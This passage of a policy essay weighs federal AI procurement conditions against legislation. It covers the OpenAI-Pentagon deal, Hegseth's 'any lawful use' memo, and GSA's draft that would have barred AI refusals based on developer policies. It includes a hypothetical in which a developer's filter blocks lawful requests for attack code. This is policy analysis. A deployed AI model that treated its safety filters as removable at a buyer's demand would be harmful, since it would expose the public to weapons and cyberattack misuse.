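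Procurement can also substitute for regulation only if the government is willing to use its buying power. In August 2025, civil rights groups urged the government to stop using xAI's Grok (Axios, 2025). They argued that Grok's record of hateful output violated the administration's own purchasing principles, and complained that xAI would not share details of its safety testing. GSA still lists Grok among its discounted offers.

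The most persuasive argument for using contracts is that they let the government try out a rule before it binds everyone. If ten agencies required incident reports within 72 hours for two years, Congress could learn how many reports arrived, which definitions caused disputes and what compliance cost. FedRAMP was such a trial before Congress wrote it into law. But a trial helps legislators only if someone collects and publishes the results, and the administration has kept its 2026 testing framework secret.

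### Tillipman's case against "regulation by contract"

Writing about military AI, Tillipman calls regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". Private agreements with individual companies now settle questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons in that field. These agreements bind only the companies that sign them, and the public often cannot read them.

Tillipman's main example is OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which they negotiated in a few days around the end of February 2026. OpenAI did not disclose the full text or what kind of agreement it was. After a public backlash, its chief executive, Sam Altman, used social media to announce new limits on domestic surveillance. Under one of them, the system "shall not be intentionally used" to spy on Americans. Tillipman points out that "intentionally" might exempt surveillance that happens as a by-product of another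 task. The wording went through neither legislative debate nor public comment.

She also doubts that a company could enforce such a limit. The government interprets its own legal authority first, and a contractor under an ordinary federal contract usually has to keep working and seek compensation later. By the time the company withdraws its technology, the use it objected to has already happened.

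Only some of this applies to safety conditions on developers. When the government enforces a term, its power to suspend or end a contract is an advantage. But a testing condition that each agency negotiated separately would still be hidden from the public, and one developer might get easier terms than another. It would also be easy to reverse, as OMB's withdrawal of its 2024 terms on testing documents showed. A standard government-wide clause with public comment would do more to reduce secrecy than to prevent reversal.

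### When the government asks for weaker safeguards

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts within 180 days. He also directed it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this could cover a developer's technical safeguards as well as its written policies.

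GSA's March draft would have extended the idea to civilian agencies. It required an irrevocable licence for any lawful government purpose and barred AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of a contractor's "discretionary policies". It specified that developers would not have to retrain a model or change its weights.

Suppose an agency's security office asks the $20 million assistant for working attack code to test an old server. The request is lawful, but the developer uses a separate filter that blocks all such code. Removing the filter requires no retraining, so the March draft could have made the refusal a breach of contract. If the same contract had required the developer to follow a safety framework that relied on the filter, the developer could not have met both requirements.

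The civil-liberties groups CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) warned that the draft would force companies to remove safeguards and deter responsible companies from working with the government. They also said its limits on human review of government data could stop a company from noticing that a model was malfunctioning. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239 7001* (2026) argued that GSA had confused responsible guardrails with arbitrary refusals.

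The Business Software Alliance, an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, also objected to GSA's terms. It told GSA that they could keep agencies from using commercial AI to prevent fraud and protect their systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trade and industry groups warn of risks* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants safety conditions in federal contracts, opposed the "any lawful use" term as well.

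The government has a serious argument. Elected officials and the courts decide what agencies may lawfully do, and a private company's policy might block urgent work that both would allow. People could die if a model refused an order during a military operation. But "any lawful use" is much too broad an answer, because it treats a refusal to help make a biological weapon like a refusal to help with an ordinary investigation.

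Competition makes such a demand harder to resist. Altman told OpenAI's staff that he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. If agencies reward the most compliant seller, developers will lose business for having stronger safeguards, which a safety condition is supposed to reward.

The government can make these demands without adopting safety conditions, so giving up the conditions would not remove the danger. But a standard clause and a testing office would make any new demand easier to impose on every developer at once. Public comment offers some protection. GSA dropped the rule against refusals from its second draft, which EPIC called a substantial improvement. That protection is limited, though, because the Pentagon could change its contracts by internal instruction, as Hegseth's memo shows.

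Congress could protect safeguards more firmly by passing a law that forbids agencies to make a developer weaken protections against severe harms, such as weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks. An agency with a real need, such as the security office in the example, could ask for a separate version with fewer restrictions. An official outside the agency would have to approve it for a named use and a fixed period. The law could also bar agencies from punishing a company that refused.

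Such a law would be hard to enforce in classified contracts, where a developer that wanted the business might quietly agree to an illegal demand. Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside agencies, would need access to those contracts.

Direct regulation carries a similar risk, because an administration could use the Senate draft's power to block releases against a company it disliked. A blocked release would harm the company far more than a lost contract. The draft would let developers go to court, which would help, but a developer could lose months of sales while it waited for a ruling.

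### Would contract conditions delay a law?

Contract conditions could reduce the pressure for legislation. A member of Congress who wanted to avoid a difficult vote could say that agencies were already testing the important models, and developers could cite the same tests when lobbying against a bill. The September accord already gives both a similar argument.

There is not much evidence that contract conditions make Congress less likely to pass a law. Congress failed to pass a frontier AI law while agencies had almost no safety conditions in their contracts, so leaving contracts alone does not seem to produce legislation. Conditions might even create support for a law, because a developer that has paid for audits to win federal sales has a reason to want its rivals to pay for them too.

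Regulation and procurement can also serve different purposes. A statute could set minimum duties for all large developers, including for models they use only internally. An agency could then ask for more in its contracts where its own use was riskier, such as stronger security for the weights of a model that handles military plans. The House draft's limits on state laws would not prevent this, because they apply to states.

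To keep contract conditions from becoming a permanent excuse not to regulate directly, the government could copy their definitions and deadlines from the FRONTIER Act, so that companies would not have to build a second compliance system later. It could also give the conditions an expiry date and have CAISI report to Congress before then on what the conditions revealed, how much they cost and which developers they did not cover.
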